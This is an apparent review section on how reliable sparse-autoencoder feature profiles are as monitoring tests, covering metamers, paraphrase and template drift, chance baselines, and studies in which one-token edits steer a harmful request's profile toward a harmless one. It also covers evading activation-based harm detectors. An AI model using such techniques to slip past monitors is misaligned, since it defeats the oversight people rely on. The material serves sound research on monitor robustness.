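In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input optimized to match the activations that a natural image or sound produces at one stage of a model. Feather and colleagues started from random noise and didn't constrain how the result looked or sounded, whereas Sabour and colleagues had kept each image close to a photograph of a different subject.

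Each metamer took 24,000 optimization steps. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations and the original's matched far better than those of randomly chosen pairs on three measures, and if the model gave the metamer and the original the same label. In networks with connections that skip layers, they matched only stages where all the branches meet. Otherwise, information about the noise could have bypassed the matched stage and changed the output, much as the residual bypasses an SAE's code.

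The experiments covered ten image models, including AlexNet and ResNet50, five of them trained on larger datasets than the others. About 20 people per experiment sorted images into 16 categories, where guessing would be correct 6% of the time. The sound experiments used two speech-recognition networks. People listened to two-second clips and picked the word in the middle of each from 793 options, where guessing would be correct about 0.1% of the time. In laboratory pilots, people identified 89% of natural images and 86% of natural speech clips, and online participants did about as well.

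For most models, people could fully recognize metamers from the early stages, which still resembled the original. Recognition fell as the matched stage got deeper. For the last stages of the image models, it was close to chance, and people's wrong answers had no consistent pattern. Late-stage metamers of the speech models sounded like noise, and people recognized them far less often than natural speech. The models recognized their metamers as well as the originals at every stage, as expected from a near-complete match.

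A few obvious explanations failed. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. Smoothing the images during the search made them somewhat more recognizable, but still far less so than photographs.

These results all support excessive invariance. They are weaker evidence than the reversible classifier results on one point, because noise doesn't have a correct label that the model missed. But they also measure where in the network the problem grows. The stages before the matched one generally had different activations for the metamer and the original, so comparing activations at an earlier stage could have distinguished the two.

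### Ensembles and graph networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each model's metamers on the other models. Most networks failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, and across models, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the ones that people recognized. Much of the invariance therefore seems specific to one network, so a search that has to work on several networks should avoid it.

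Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, optimized one image against three or four networks in turn, switching every ten steps for 40,000 steps in total. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. About 25 other networks then classified the resulting images, with an average accuracy of 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late layers. In most earlier experiments, accuracy for late layers was under 20%.

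Ensembles of convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, produced recognizable images even from late layers, but ensembles of standard vision transformers did not. The study measured recognition by machines, not people, and it stopped at 80% of the networks' depth, before the final stages where Feather's participants did worst.

The other extension moves from perception to graph neural networks, which work on items joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations, and typically assign a label to each item. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, kept the links fixed, replaced every item's description with random values, and optimized those values until the first layer's activations matched those from the original descriptions. They used six types of network and five datasets.

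On Cora, a citation dataset, the new descriptions had a cosine similarity of 10% to 15% with the originals, yet the networks gave 95% to 97% of the papers the same label. On Squirrel, a set of linked Wikipedia pages, the labels agreed for 82% to 91% of items. A complete match of the first layer would have made agreement 100%, so some labels differed because the search didn't match that layer completely. The study mainly supports excessive invariance, but it also gives another case where some outputs changed despite a close match. Its evidence that the networks are wrong is weak because Xu and colleagues used low similarity as a stand-in for human judgment, and nobody decided what the correct labels for the new descriptions would be.

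Their theory counts free directions much as one can for an SAE. There are $d-r$ of them, where $d$ is how many numbers describe an item and $r$ is how many independent directions the layer responds to. Widening the layer tends to raise $r$. In their experiments, networks with 64 units per layer had less excess invariance than those with 16.

A search that changed the links failed to produce metamers. The resulting graphs had nearly the same structure as the originals, but only about 80% of the labels agreed. Xu and colleagues conclude that no such metamers exist for the two networks they tried. A failed search can't prove that, but it does suggest that these networks are far more sensitive to links than to descriptions.

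### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training generates small, harmful changes to the inputs during training and teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. Feather and colleagues found that people recognized metamers from all five adversarially trained image models significantly better than those from standard models. There was no strong reason to expect this improvement, because adversarial training targets excessive sensitivity. Training with random changes of the same size didn't produce it. For speech, altering the model's map of sound energy by frequency and time worked better than altering the raw sound wave. Even so, people never recognized the late-stage metamers as well as natural images or speech.

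A model's resistance to adversarial changes does not fully explain how well people recognized its metamers. Across 26 image models, the two correlated at 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained models scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but people recognized the metamers of one much better. The model with the more recognizable metamers filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal image maps, while the other began with a stage inspired by the visual cortex.

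In graph networks, adversarial training reduced excess invariance more consistently than the two changes of architecture that Xu and colleagues compared it with.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports the opposite effect. Networks trained to withstand any change below a set size were more vulnerable than undefended networks to changes that alter the correct label but not the network's answer. The results are compatible because the two searches covered different inputs. Jacobsen's attack stayed within the set size, and training a network to keep its answer for every change that small probably also teaches it to ignore the few that alter the correct label. Feather's metamers started from noise, far from any training image, where adversarial training seems to have removed some of the invariances peculiar to the network.

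## How feature profiles vary when nobody is optimizing them

Most inputs to an overlap test come from people who aren't trying to beat it. They reword requests, translate them, add background or paste them into templates, and each of these edits changes the feature profile somewhat. Before choosing a pass mark, a tester needs to know how much overlap remains after a harmless edit and how much two unrelated inputs overlap.

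### Wording, language and script

Karne measured several such changes separately, using 300 sentences from a translation benchmark in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Comparing the two versions of a Serbian sentence therefore isolates the effect of script.

| What differs between the two sentences | Average Jaccard index |
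|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic letters) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

If both sets are the same size, an index of 0.63 means that a paraphrase replaces roughly 23% of the active features. Changing only the alphabet replaces about 16%.

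These figures come from one model and one set of SAEs. On Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different project, the change of script scored 0.48 instead of 0.73. On Gemma, a dictionary of 262,000 features gave consistently lower scores than one of 16,000. A pass mark that suits one SAE may be far too strict for another.

Harmless variation also affects some users more than others. Karne chose features that responded to a sentence's topic in both English and Russian, then checked whether they responded to other versions of the same sentence. At layer 53, the features failed to respond to 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. Karne suspects the cause is a lack of training data, since Serbian makes up a fraction of a percent of web pages. A tester who sets the pass mark on English paraphrases would probably reject harmless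 Serbian requests more often than harmless English ones.

### Adding an adjective

Active features carry information about meaning. Bolik and colleagues took 30,000 short snippets from a large text collection and scored pairs by how many active features their best-matching tokens shared. High-scoring snippets formed sensible groups, such as reports of political conferences or encyclopedia pages that list the meanings of a name.

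They also used the Jaccard index to cluster nouns such as "hawk" and "penguin", and compared the clusters with human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best layer scored between 0.22 and 0.47, depending on the model and SAE. Comparing the activations directly did about as well or slightly better. Within a category, overlap was almost unrelated to how typical people find an item, so it didn't reflect the common view that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

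The same researchers then tested a much smaller change. They compared the features active on the noun in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but across 200 such phrases and eight models, the noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its original features when the adjective was added.

The loss depended on the layer and on the number of adjectives:

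- With one adjective, the loss was smallest in the early layers and leveled off at around 50% in the deeper ones.
- Going up to five adjectives typically added about 20 percentage points. The first adjective usually did the most damage, and the curve flattened after the second.

If the noun's feature set stays the same size, losing 20% of its original features gives a Jaccard index of 0.67, and losing 50% gives 0.33. With a pass mark of 0.6, the yellow shovel fails wherever it loses more than a quarter of its features. In the deeper layers it would score below Karne's average for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, although the two studies used different token positions.

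SAEs can, in principle, combine concepts cleanly. When Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations by adding known directions together, sufficiently wide SAEs largely kept the features of each part, with Jaccard scores mostly between 0.8 and 1. Some of the features lost in real models had been active on the noun at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Except in Mistral-7B, most of these had weak rather than strongly negative encoder values by the time they disappeared. The researchers examined two explanations, interference between feature directions and the replacement of general features by more specific ones, but neither accounted for the whole pattern.

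### Features close to the cutoff

When a TopK SAE's active set is full, a new feature can become active only if another drops out. To study which features drop out, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase.

Common features, active on at least half of the activations, almost always survived, but rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5%, often didn't. To find out why, the researchers trained SAEs with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, the number of features the SAE selects. Dictionary size made almost no difference, but raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced the survival rate of rare features from 65% to 50%.

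With a large $k$, the last feature selected and the first one rejected often have nearly equal scores. In the largest SAE, with $k = 128$, the gap was under 0.01 for 54% of examples. A paraphrase can then change the active set by reordering features that were almost tied. One rare feature ranked 128th and made the cutoff by 0.022. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it fell to 155th and dropped out. In general, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, while those farthest from it dropped out 0.6% of the time.

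In an overlap test, a larger $k$ shrinks the residual, which the test doesn't measure, but makes the profile less stable under harmless rewording. Rare features are a particular concern because they may well be the ones a tester cares about, while common features keep the overlap score high.

Rare features survived 93% to 99% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B but about 65% to 67% in Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations over its tokens before encoding them, so the rates might differ for a test that uses only the final token. An extra training penalty recovered about nine percentage points on GPT-2 but did not help on Gemma.

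### Added context and templates

Users and products often add text around an unchanged request, such as background information or a standard template. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* compares these additions with small edits to punctuation and words. The experiment tested six kinds of change on 1,000 prompts, using 27 SAEs from eight language models. It measured changes in feature strength at a token that stayed the same, and counted only features that responded repeatedly and in a consistent direction.

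Added context and wrappers caused larger shifts than local edits in all 27 SAEs. With each SAE's average shift scaled to 1, the two groups differed by 0.87 on average. Given four kinds of context or wrapper and two kinds of local edit, that difference means context and wrappers caused shifts roughly three times as large. A pass mark based on small rewordings could therefore reject the same request once a product places it in its usual template.

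The shifts were also fairly predictable. On new variants of the same changes, the chosen features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features drawn at random from the same candidates. A tester who knows which templates a product uses could therefore record profiles with those templates in place.

Shifts of this kind can also affect a feature-based detector. The researchers trained linear classifiers on SAE features to recognize unsafe prompts, then kept the classifiers fixed while they changed the prompts. At most 20 recurring features accounted for 43% of the feature contributions to the resulting score changes in a Gemma model and 56% in a Llama model. For some prompts that the classifiers had originally classified correctly, they misclassified several variants.

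### Harm detectors under rewording

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports a larger test, covering 38 detectors. Some compare activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and others are probes, small classifiers trained on activations. Because none uses SAE features, the results are indirect evidence about overlap tests, but they show how much a reading of the model's internal state can weaken when a request is reworded.

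The detectors were almost perfect on requests like those used to develop them. The researchers then assembled 2,248 reworded requests. These included harmful requests written in slang, with misspellings or with a persuasive justification, and harmless requests containing alarming words. Nobody had tuned the requests against the detectors, although some used wrappers designed to get past a model's refusals.

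Each of the 15 models studied can act as a detector by refusing requests. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful reworded requests and about 4.5% of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. One detector compares activations with class averages. It caught 44% of the harmful requests using the activation just before the reply begins, but only 23% using the activation at the end of the user's instruction, about the same as a simple classifier based on word counts.

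The improvement from 32% to 44% is weaker evidence of an independent check than it looks. Just before the reply, the detector's score closely followed each model's own decision whether to refuse. Part of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' phrase-matching rule had missed. In a separate check of 135 replies to harmful requests that the rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

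A harm detector that follows the model's decision is likely to miss harmful requests that the model is willing to answer. An overlap test, however, is meant to predict whether the model will behave as it did before, so activations that reflect the coming decision could be useful. Measuring overlap at the token just before the reply may therefore predict refusals better, though this experiment didn't test that.

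### Chance and saturation

A high overlap score means little without knowing what unrelated inputs would score. Suppose that two inputs each activate $n$ features, chosen at random from $M$. On average they share $n^2/M$ features, so the expected Jaccard index is approximately

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{n^2/M}{2n - n^2/M} = \frac{n}{2M-n}.$$

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained a single SAE to serve several language models, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time. Random overlap would be 0.0005 by the formula, and the researchers put it at about 0.001. When two different models processed the same text, the overlap was about 0.60, hundreds of times either chance figure.

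But real inputs don't activate features at random, since some features respond to many ordinary texts. Karne's SAEs had 16,384 features, with about 22 active per text at a middle layer, so the formula gives 0.0007. Unrelated English and Russian sentences scored 0.13, nearly 200 times as much. A tester who relied on the formula would mistake the normal overlap between unrelated texts for a strong match.

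At the other extreme, scores can be high because almost every input activates the same few features. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) applied an SAE to messages that two models exchange as vectors instead of text. They pooled the active features for each of nine benchmarks and found an average Jaccard index of 0.906 between benchmarks. Only 50 of the SAE's 4,096 features were ever active.

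If each benchmark used 47 or 48 of those 50 features, random selections from the 50 would score between 0.89 and 0.92. Random selections from all 4,096 would score about 0.006. The 0.906 result could therefore be 150 times chance or no better than chance, depending on which features we assume could have been active. Wu and Zhu warn that saturation may have inflated their scores and call for comparisons with sets of the same size.

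Pooling over many tokens can cause saturation even when each token activates few features. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently, the probability that it appears somewhere in a 500-token document is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99.$$

If a profile records each feature's maximum over all tokens, two long documents will share most of their active features whatever they are about. When Karne profiled sentences this way, the similarity scores came close to 1.0. Only final-token profiles clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones.

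An overlap score is therefore useful only when compared with a matched null model, which estimates the overlap between inputs that lack the similarity being tested but are otherwise alike. The unrelated inputs should have the same language, length and template as the related ones, and the tester should use the same SAE, layer and token positions for both. Karne's 0.13, for example, is the wrong baseline for English paraphrases, because two unrelated English sentences share a language and a script and might well score higher.

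The average of the null scores isn't enough either, because an overlap test usually accepts an input that matches any tested profile. Suppose that one unrelated pair in 10,000 passes by chance, and that the tester has recorded 10,000 profiles. If the comparisons are independent, an unrelated input has a probability of

$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

of matching at least one of them. To find the real rate of accidental matches, the tester should compare each unrelated input with the whole set of profiles and record its highest score.

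### Choosing a pass mark

The pass mark should be above the usual score for unrelated inputs and below the usual score for harmless variations. Karne's averages give a rough idea of the consequences of different pass marks. The table below assumes that both profiles have 22 active features.

| Pass mark | Features of the new input that may differ | Changes whose average score passes |
|---|---|---|
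| 0.90 | 1 of 22 | None |
| 0.60 | 5 of 22 | Script, wording |
| 0.35 | 10 of 22 | Script, wording, language, and all three together |

A threshold of 0.90 leaves little room for unfamiliar features, but the average Serbian sentence would fail if only its alphabet changed. A test this strict would cover few inputs beyond near-copies of those already tested. At a threshold of 0.60, the average English paraphrase passes by only 0.03, so a substantial share of paraphrases would probably fail.

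With a threshold of 0.35, the average Russian paraphrase of an English sentence passes, and so does an input with ten features that the tested input lacked. Someone trying to mimic a tested profile can deliberately use all of that tolerance, and Li and colleagues' one-token edits suggest that a very small change can be enough to raise a score.

Setting a separate threshold for each language or template would treat ordinary users more fairly. But an attacker can choose the language and often the template, so the test would be only as strict as its most lenient threshold.

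Alternatively, the tester can keep a high mark and record more profiles, including paraphrases, translations and requests in their usual templates. Fewer harmless inputs would then fail. But the tester would have to check the model's behavior on every added input, and accidental matches would become more common.

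## Experiments that steer feature profiles by changing one token

Li and colleagues searched for a single token that would move a text's feature profile as far as possible in a chosen direction, whereas paraphrases and translations shift the profile by accident. They released a first version in May 2025 as *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* and published the final one in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They measured robustness, meaning how far a profile moves when the text barely changes, but didn't test whether someone could use that movement to hide bad behavior from a tester.

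### Texts, edits and goals

The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, with published SAEs of 16,000 to 131,000 features. The texts came from four datasets: harmful requests (AdvBench), news headlines (AG News), sentences from film reviews (SST2), and sentences about art and science that the researchers generated. In each setting, they used 200 pairs of unrelated texts, each with an original and a target.

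Each pair of texts had to start with an overlap below 30%, or below 35% for the 2B model. Overlap is the share of the strongest features that two texts have in common, which gives higher numbers than the Jaccard index. The 2B model's limit was probably higher because, as Li and colleagues note, small models and their SAEs are worse at telling unrelated texts apart.

The researchers got one profile per text by adding a short prompt that made the model summarize the text, then encoding the activation at one position in one mid-to-late layer. A gradient-guided search then selected one token to replace or append. They repeated the search at different positions in the text and averaged the results. Someone trying to pass an overlap test would use only the best position, so the averages understate how much one token can change the profile.

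The searches had four goals:

| | Whole profile | Single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Reduce the overlap with the original text | Activate one of the original's weakest features, or silence one of its strongest |
| Targeted | Increase the overlap with the target text | Switch a feature on or off to match the target |

Of the four, only the targeted search on a whole profile resembles an attempt to pass an overlap test. An untargeted search makes a familiar text look unfamiliar, so an overlap test would reject the altered text. The single-feature goals matter mostly for feature-based detectors.

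Counting a changed profile as a failure requires some idea of how much the meaning changed. Li and colleagues use $d_x$, the number of token edits that separate two texts, as a stand-in for $d_c$, their distance in meaning. They assume that for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$,

$$L_1\,d_x \le d_c \le L_2\,d_x.$$

The right-hand side limits how much one edit can change the meaning, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The left-hand side requires texts many edits apart to differ a lot in meaning, but a paraphrase in entirely new words does not. The assumption is reasonable as a rough average, but some of the changes the study counts as failures may be correct responses to a changed text.

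### Whole-profile results

Changing a single token could nearly double the feature overlap with an unrelated target. In untargeted searches, changing one token reduced the overlap with the original from 100% to roughly 20–30%.

The paper prints absolute figures for four of its more effective targeted edits. The last column converts them to the Jaccard index.

| Original text | Target text | Overlap before | Overlap after | Jaccard after |
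|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a tutorial on insider trading | Question about analog watches | 28.7% | 57.9% | 0.41 |
| Headline about falling sales | Headline about the runner El Guerrouj | 27.1% | 61.3% | 0.44 |
| Praise for a frightening film | Complaint about a film's stale lesson | 29.2% | 67.3% | 0.51 |
| Sentence about abstract sculpture | The same El Guerrouj headline | 28.0% | 54.5% | 0.37 |

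The second edit changed "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August". A reader might find the new headline odd but wouldn't connect it with running.

All four edits would pass an overlap test with a Jaccard threshold of 0.35, as would Karne's average Russian paraphrase of an English sentence. None would pass at 0.60, which requires two equally large profiles to share at least 75% of their features. The results therefore weaken the case for a lenient test much more than for a strict one.

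Appending a token worked better than replacing one. On news headlines in the first version, an appended token increased the overlap with the target more than twice as much as the average replacement did, in both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. This may be partly because an appended token is closer to the position whose activation the SAE encodes.

Untargeted searches on whole profiles succeeded more often than targeted ones. Li and colleagues explain that suppressing the dominant features is generally easier than producing a specific new set. Some of the most effective replacement tokens came from computer code. In a headline about Office Depot's profits, replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a component of Apple's app software, left a 23.8% overlap with the original profile.

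An SAE that activates software features on that headline isn't obviously wrong, since the headline now contains a software term. The study's overlap measure can also exaggerate the loss. If a text has 50 active features and a new token activates 30 stronger ones, only 20 of the old features remain among the strongest 50. The overlap is then 40%, even if all 50 old features are still active. This can happen with the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma, but in Llama's TopK SAE the 30 displaced features would go to zero.

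### Switching single features on and off

The targeted searches could manipulate over 60% of the chosen features, and about 90% when the goal was to silence a feature. The researchers chose features that were active on one text of the pair and inactive on the other, so every chosen feature was already known to be able to change.

Features chosen without a target were much harder to manipulate. The first version gives both sets of results for news headlines, covering Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B:

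- With a target, the search activated 57–64% of the chosen features and silenced 84–95%.
- Without one, it silenced 24–29% of the original's strongest features and never managed to activate the weakest.

Li and colleagues suspect that many of the weakest features are dead, meaning no input activates them, and that some of the strongest activate on almost every input. Neither kind would be much use in a detector, so the targeted results are probably the better guide to features people would want to monitor.

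Replacing one token could greatly change a feature's rank. In a headline about Google's shares, replacing "bounce" with "estate" moved one feature from 9,715th place to 9th. Replacing "to" with "mycelium" in "Colgate to cut workforce" moved another from 4th to 1,247th.

Li and colleagues also attacked two features with clear descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE features. One responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who is stabbed "several times" and hurls a radio, changing "several" to "Mesozoic" stopped the feature from activating on "hurled", ten words later. They suggest that selective features like this one are especially easy to manipulate, but two chosen examples can't show how often such attacks succeed.

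Silencing one feature at one position is also easier than evading a detector such as *Qwen-Scope*'s toxicity classifier, which checks several features at every token. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attackers can evade detectors that read activations, including ones based on SAE features, though with limits.

### Other layers and other models

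Li and colleagues repeated the whole-profile searches at several depths of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In deeper layers, targeted searches were less successful, while untargeted ones removed more of the original profile. A tester worried about false matches might therefore prefer a deeper layer, but might then reject more harmless text if ordinary edits also change deeper profiles more.

Each search optimized the profile at a single layer. Matching several layers simultaneously is harder, and success at each layer separately doesn't show that changing one token could match them all.

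The researchers then tested whether an edit found on one model also affects the profile in another. They could do this only for whole profiles, because features with the same number in two models' SAEs don't correspond. The edits still worked, but less well. The researchers call the loss "notable" in the main text but "marginal" in the chart's caption, so it is hard to tell how large it was.

Even partial transfer helps an attacker who has no copy of the target model, because the attacker could search for edits on an open model instead. Transfer also suggests that part of the match may be genuine, even though a person sees no resemblance. A token that merely exploits a quirk of one SAE shouldn't do much to a different model with a different SAE. If a token moves both models' profiles towards the same target, the edited text may have become more like the target in some way that both models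 represent.

### The synonym control

Some of the change would occur with any edit. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. They then averaged the overlap with the original.

| Model | SAE features | Overlap after one synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
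| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

Substituting one ordinary synonym, a harmless edit, thus removed about 30% of the overlap, roughly two fifths of the 70–80% that an untargeted search removed. Within each Gemma model, the larger SAE was less stable, which agrees with Karne's comparison of dictionary sizes.

The synonyms reduced feature overlap more than expected from Karne's results. An overlap of 66–73% is a Jaccard index of about 0.49 to 0.58, whereas Karne's full paraphrases averaged 0.63. The two studies used different models, SAEs and token positions, and Li and colleagues compared only the strongest features, so neither figure is a general estimate.

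Synonyms never changed the status of the selected single features. This is encouraging for detectors, but the test was mild because the selected features were among the strongest or weakest on each text. Huang and colleagues found that features close to the cutoff are the most likely to drop out.

Li and colleagues estimate that the best overlap with an unrelated target was only about 15 percentage points below the overlap after a synonym, which leaves a tester little room to set a threshold that separates the two. A threshold of 70% on their measure would reject all four of the targeted edits printed in the paper, but it would also reject the average synonym on two of the five SAEs. At 60%, the average synonym would pass on every SAE, but so would two of the four edits.

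Li and colleagues used synonyms as a control only in the untargeted setting, so the control can't show how often an arbitrary token increases the overlap with an unrelated text. For a fair comparison with the targeted searches, one could try as many random tokens as the search did and keep the best. The difference in overlap would show how much the match depends on gradients and how much on having many attempts.

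### How much the model itself changed

If the edit changed the activation as much as it changed the profile, the SAE's output would reflect a real difference. According to the final version's abstract, the edits manipulate the features "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". The main evidence for this comes from linear probes, which are applied directly to the activations, without an SAE.

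Li and colleagues trained a probe for each combination of model and dataset. The probes detected whether a request was harmful, a headline was about business, a review was positive, or a sentence was about art or the humanities. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. The researchers then ran each probe on 600 edited texts and compared how often it missed the concept before and after the edits.

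| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +2.3 points | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business headline | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive review | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Art or humanities | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it did not change in four of the twelve combinations. This is good evidence that the activations still encoded the broad subject or tone of the edited texts. A harmful request still registered as harmful even when its SAE profile had changed considerably, so a probe could serve as a second check alongside the features.

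The abstract's claim about activations as a whole goes further than this evidence. A probe reads one direction among thousands, and the activation can move a long way in the others without affecting it. It must in fact have moved some distance, because the SAE encoder is a fixed function of the activation. Before thresholding, an edit that changes $h$ to $h'$ changes the value of feature $i$ by

$$|w_i\cdot(h'-h)| \le \|w_i\|\,\|h'-h\|.$$

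If $w_i$ has length 1 and the feature is 2 above a fixed threshold, silencing it requires the activation to move by at least 2. Features near the threshold can change when the activation moves only slightly, and many features may be that close. But the searches also displaced strong features. In one example, only two of a text's five strongest features stayed in the top five. Ahlers and colleagues describe the finding as a change in features without a substantial change in activations, but the probe results don't support a claim that strong.

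The probes also tested only for the original's concept, not the target's. When an insider-trading request gains features from a question about watches, its activation may have moved towards that of the watch question while remaining recognizable as a harmful request. The SAE features would then accurately represent both the harmful request and the shift towards watches. Probes trained on the target's subject could have distinguished this case from one where the SAE gives a false reading.

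Averages over a sample of edited texts can also hide exceptions. The 600 texts were chosen at random, whereas an overlap test would accept only the closest matches. The activations of those matches most need checking, because they may have moved furthest.

The first version claimed instead that the edits did not notably affect the model's outputs. It used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether two summaries were about the same topic. For the final version, the researchers read samples of the summaries themselves and found that they rarely reflected the added token. Some summaries differed, possibly because of randomness. The study didn't measure the full range of later behavior, such as whether the model refused the same requests or answered as accurately, so it doesn't show whether behavior can change while the feature profile matches a tested one.

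### How close the edits come to mimicry

The insider-trading example resembles mimicry in outline. Suppose a tester had recorded the feature profile of the watch question and found that the model answers it harmlessly. If the edited request matched that profile, an overlap test would count it as covered by that result. But the edited request would still be about insider trading, so the model would probably respond to it differently.

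But the match is partial. If both profiles have 50 features, an overlap of 57.9% means that about 29 are shared and 21 are not. Features for crime or evasion could easily be among the 21. A tester who checked which features were new, instead of relying on one score, might notice them.

The match also covers only one position in one layer. The model can still use the request's other tokens, so its behavior would plausibly stay close to the original's. But a tester could also check other positions and layers, and a profile that included earlier tokens would probably expose much of the difference.

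Even with a better search, the remaining gap might be hard to close. As more features match the target, later layers receive more of what the target text would give them, and the model's behavior may start to change accordingly. The edited texts keep their meaning at about 58% overlap, but this doesn't show that they would at 90%. Mimicry at that level would need a text whose original meaning survives outside the matched features, in the residual or at other positions.

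However, the searches could change only one token, and Li and colleagues ran everything on a single graphics processor. They expect more computing power to produce stronger results. Changing four or five tokens might also produce a much closer match. The reported overlaps are therefore a lower limit on what someone could reach, and the experiments don't show the upper limit.

### Later work and the case for repairing SAEs

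As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or a search that matches a whole profile much more closely. Related papers address different questions. For example, *ADAPT* (2026) optimizes text to activate one chosen feature as strongly as possible, to show people what the feature responds to. It confirms that text can be tuned to a single feature, but it doesn't require the text to stay close to an original or match any other part of a profile.

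*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$. Adversarial text optimized against the ordinary model succeeded against the modified one 0.5% of the time when the SAE kept 32 or 64 features, and 2.3% of the time when it kept 128 or 256. Inserting the SAE in an early layer worked best, and inserting it later reduced both robustness and ordinary performance.

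One possible reason is that the adversarial text relied partly on the residual, which the inserted SAE removes. Another is that the search was run against a different model, since adversarial text often works less well on a model it wasn't optimized for. Either way, the experiment measured whether attacks succeeded, not whether profiles matched. An SAE can make an attack fail and still produce profiles that are easy to manipulate.

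Li and colleagues say that their results should not be read "as a verdict against SAEs". The first version of their paper concluded that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring. The final abstract limits that conclusion to features used "without further denoising or postprocessing". They suggest that researchers look for ways to separate the reliable signals from the rest, and that the searches themselves could help identify features that are too easy to manipulate.

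A tester could follow this suggestion by leaving such features out of the profile, so that the overlap score depends on features that withstood the search. But those features may have withstood only that search, as happened with many of the image detectors Tramèr reviewed. Removing features also leaves more of the activation unmeasured, so even if the filtered profile is harder to imitate, it could permit more variation in the model's behavior.

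## Experiments in which features stay fixed and behavior changes

Li and colleagues changed a text and measured how far its features moved. In two experiments from 2026, researchers instead kept features fixed and changed something else. Cui and colleagues held a chosen set of features fixed and altered the rest of the activation. Ahlers and colleagues altered the SAE's decoder, which doesn't change the code of any given activation. The outcome changed in both experiments, but neither team caused the change by choosing a text.

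### Features that influence a behavior and features that determine it

To show that a feature matters, researchers usually ablate it, which means setting it to zero while the model runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports ablations of features that recur when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. On one such task, zeroing nine features at the final token cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing random sets of nine similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The researchers added the reconstruction residual back each time, so poor reconstruction can't explain the drop.

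These nine features influence the behavior, but an overlap test relies on the stronger assumption that a set of features determines it. Let $z_S(h)$ be the values of the features in a set $S$ on activation $h$, and let $B(h)$ be the model's behavior when its later layers receive $h$.

- $S$ *influences* the behavior if changing $z_S$ changes $B$ for some activation.
- $S$ *determines* the behavior at the values $c$ if $B(h)$ is the same for every activation with $z_S(h) = c$.

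Cui and colleagues call a set of features a "causal handle" if it influences a behavior and a "complete intervention bottleneck" if it determines the behavior. One successful ablation proves influence, but the behavior may still depend on something outside the set. A set determines the behavior only if every activation with the same feature values produces the same behavior, so no number of ablations can prove determination, and a single exception refutes it.

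*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends checking whether ablating a feature removes a concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether the feature alone is enough to represent the concept (sufficiency), and whether the feature's effects match the concept (specificity). Even a feature that passes all three checks might not determine the model's behavior, because something else in the activation could override it.

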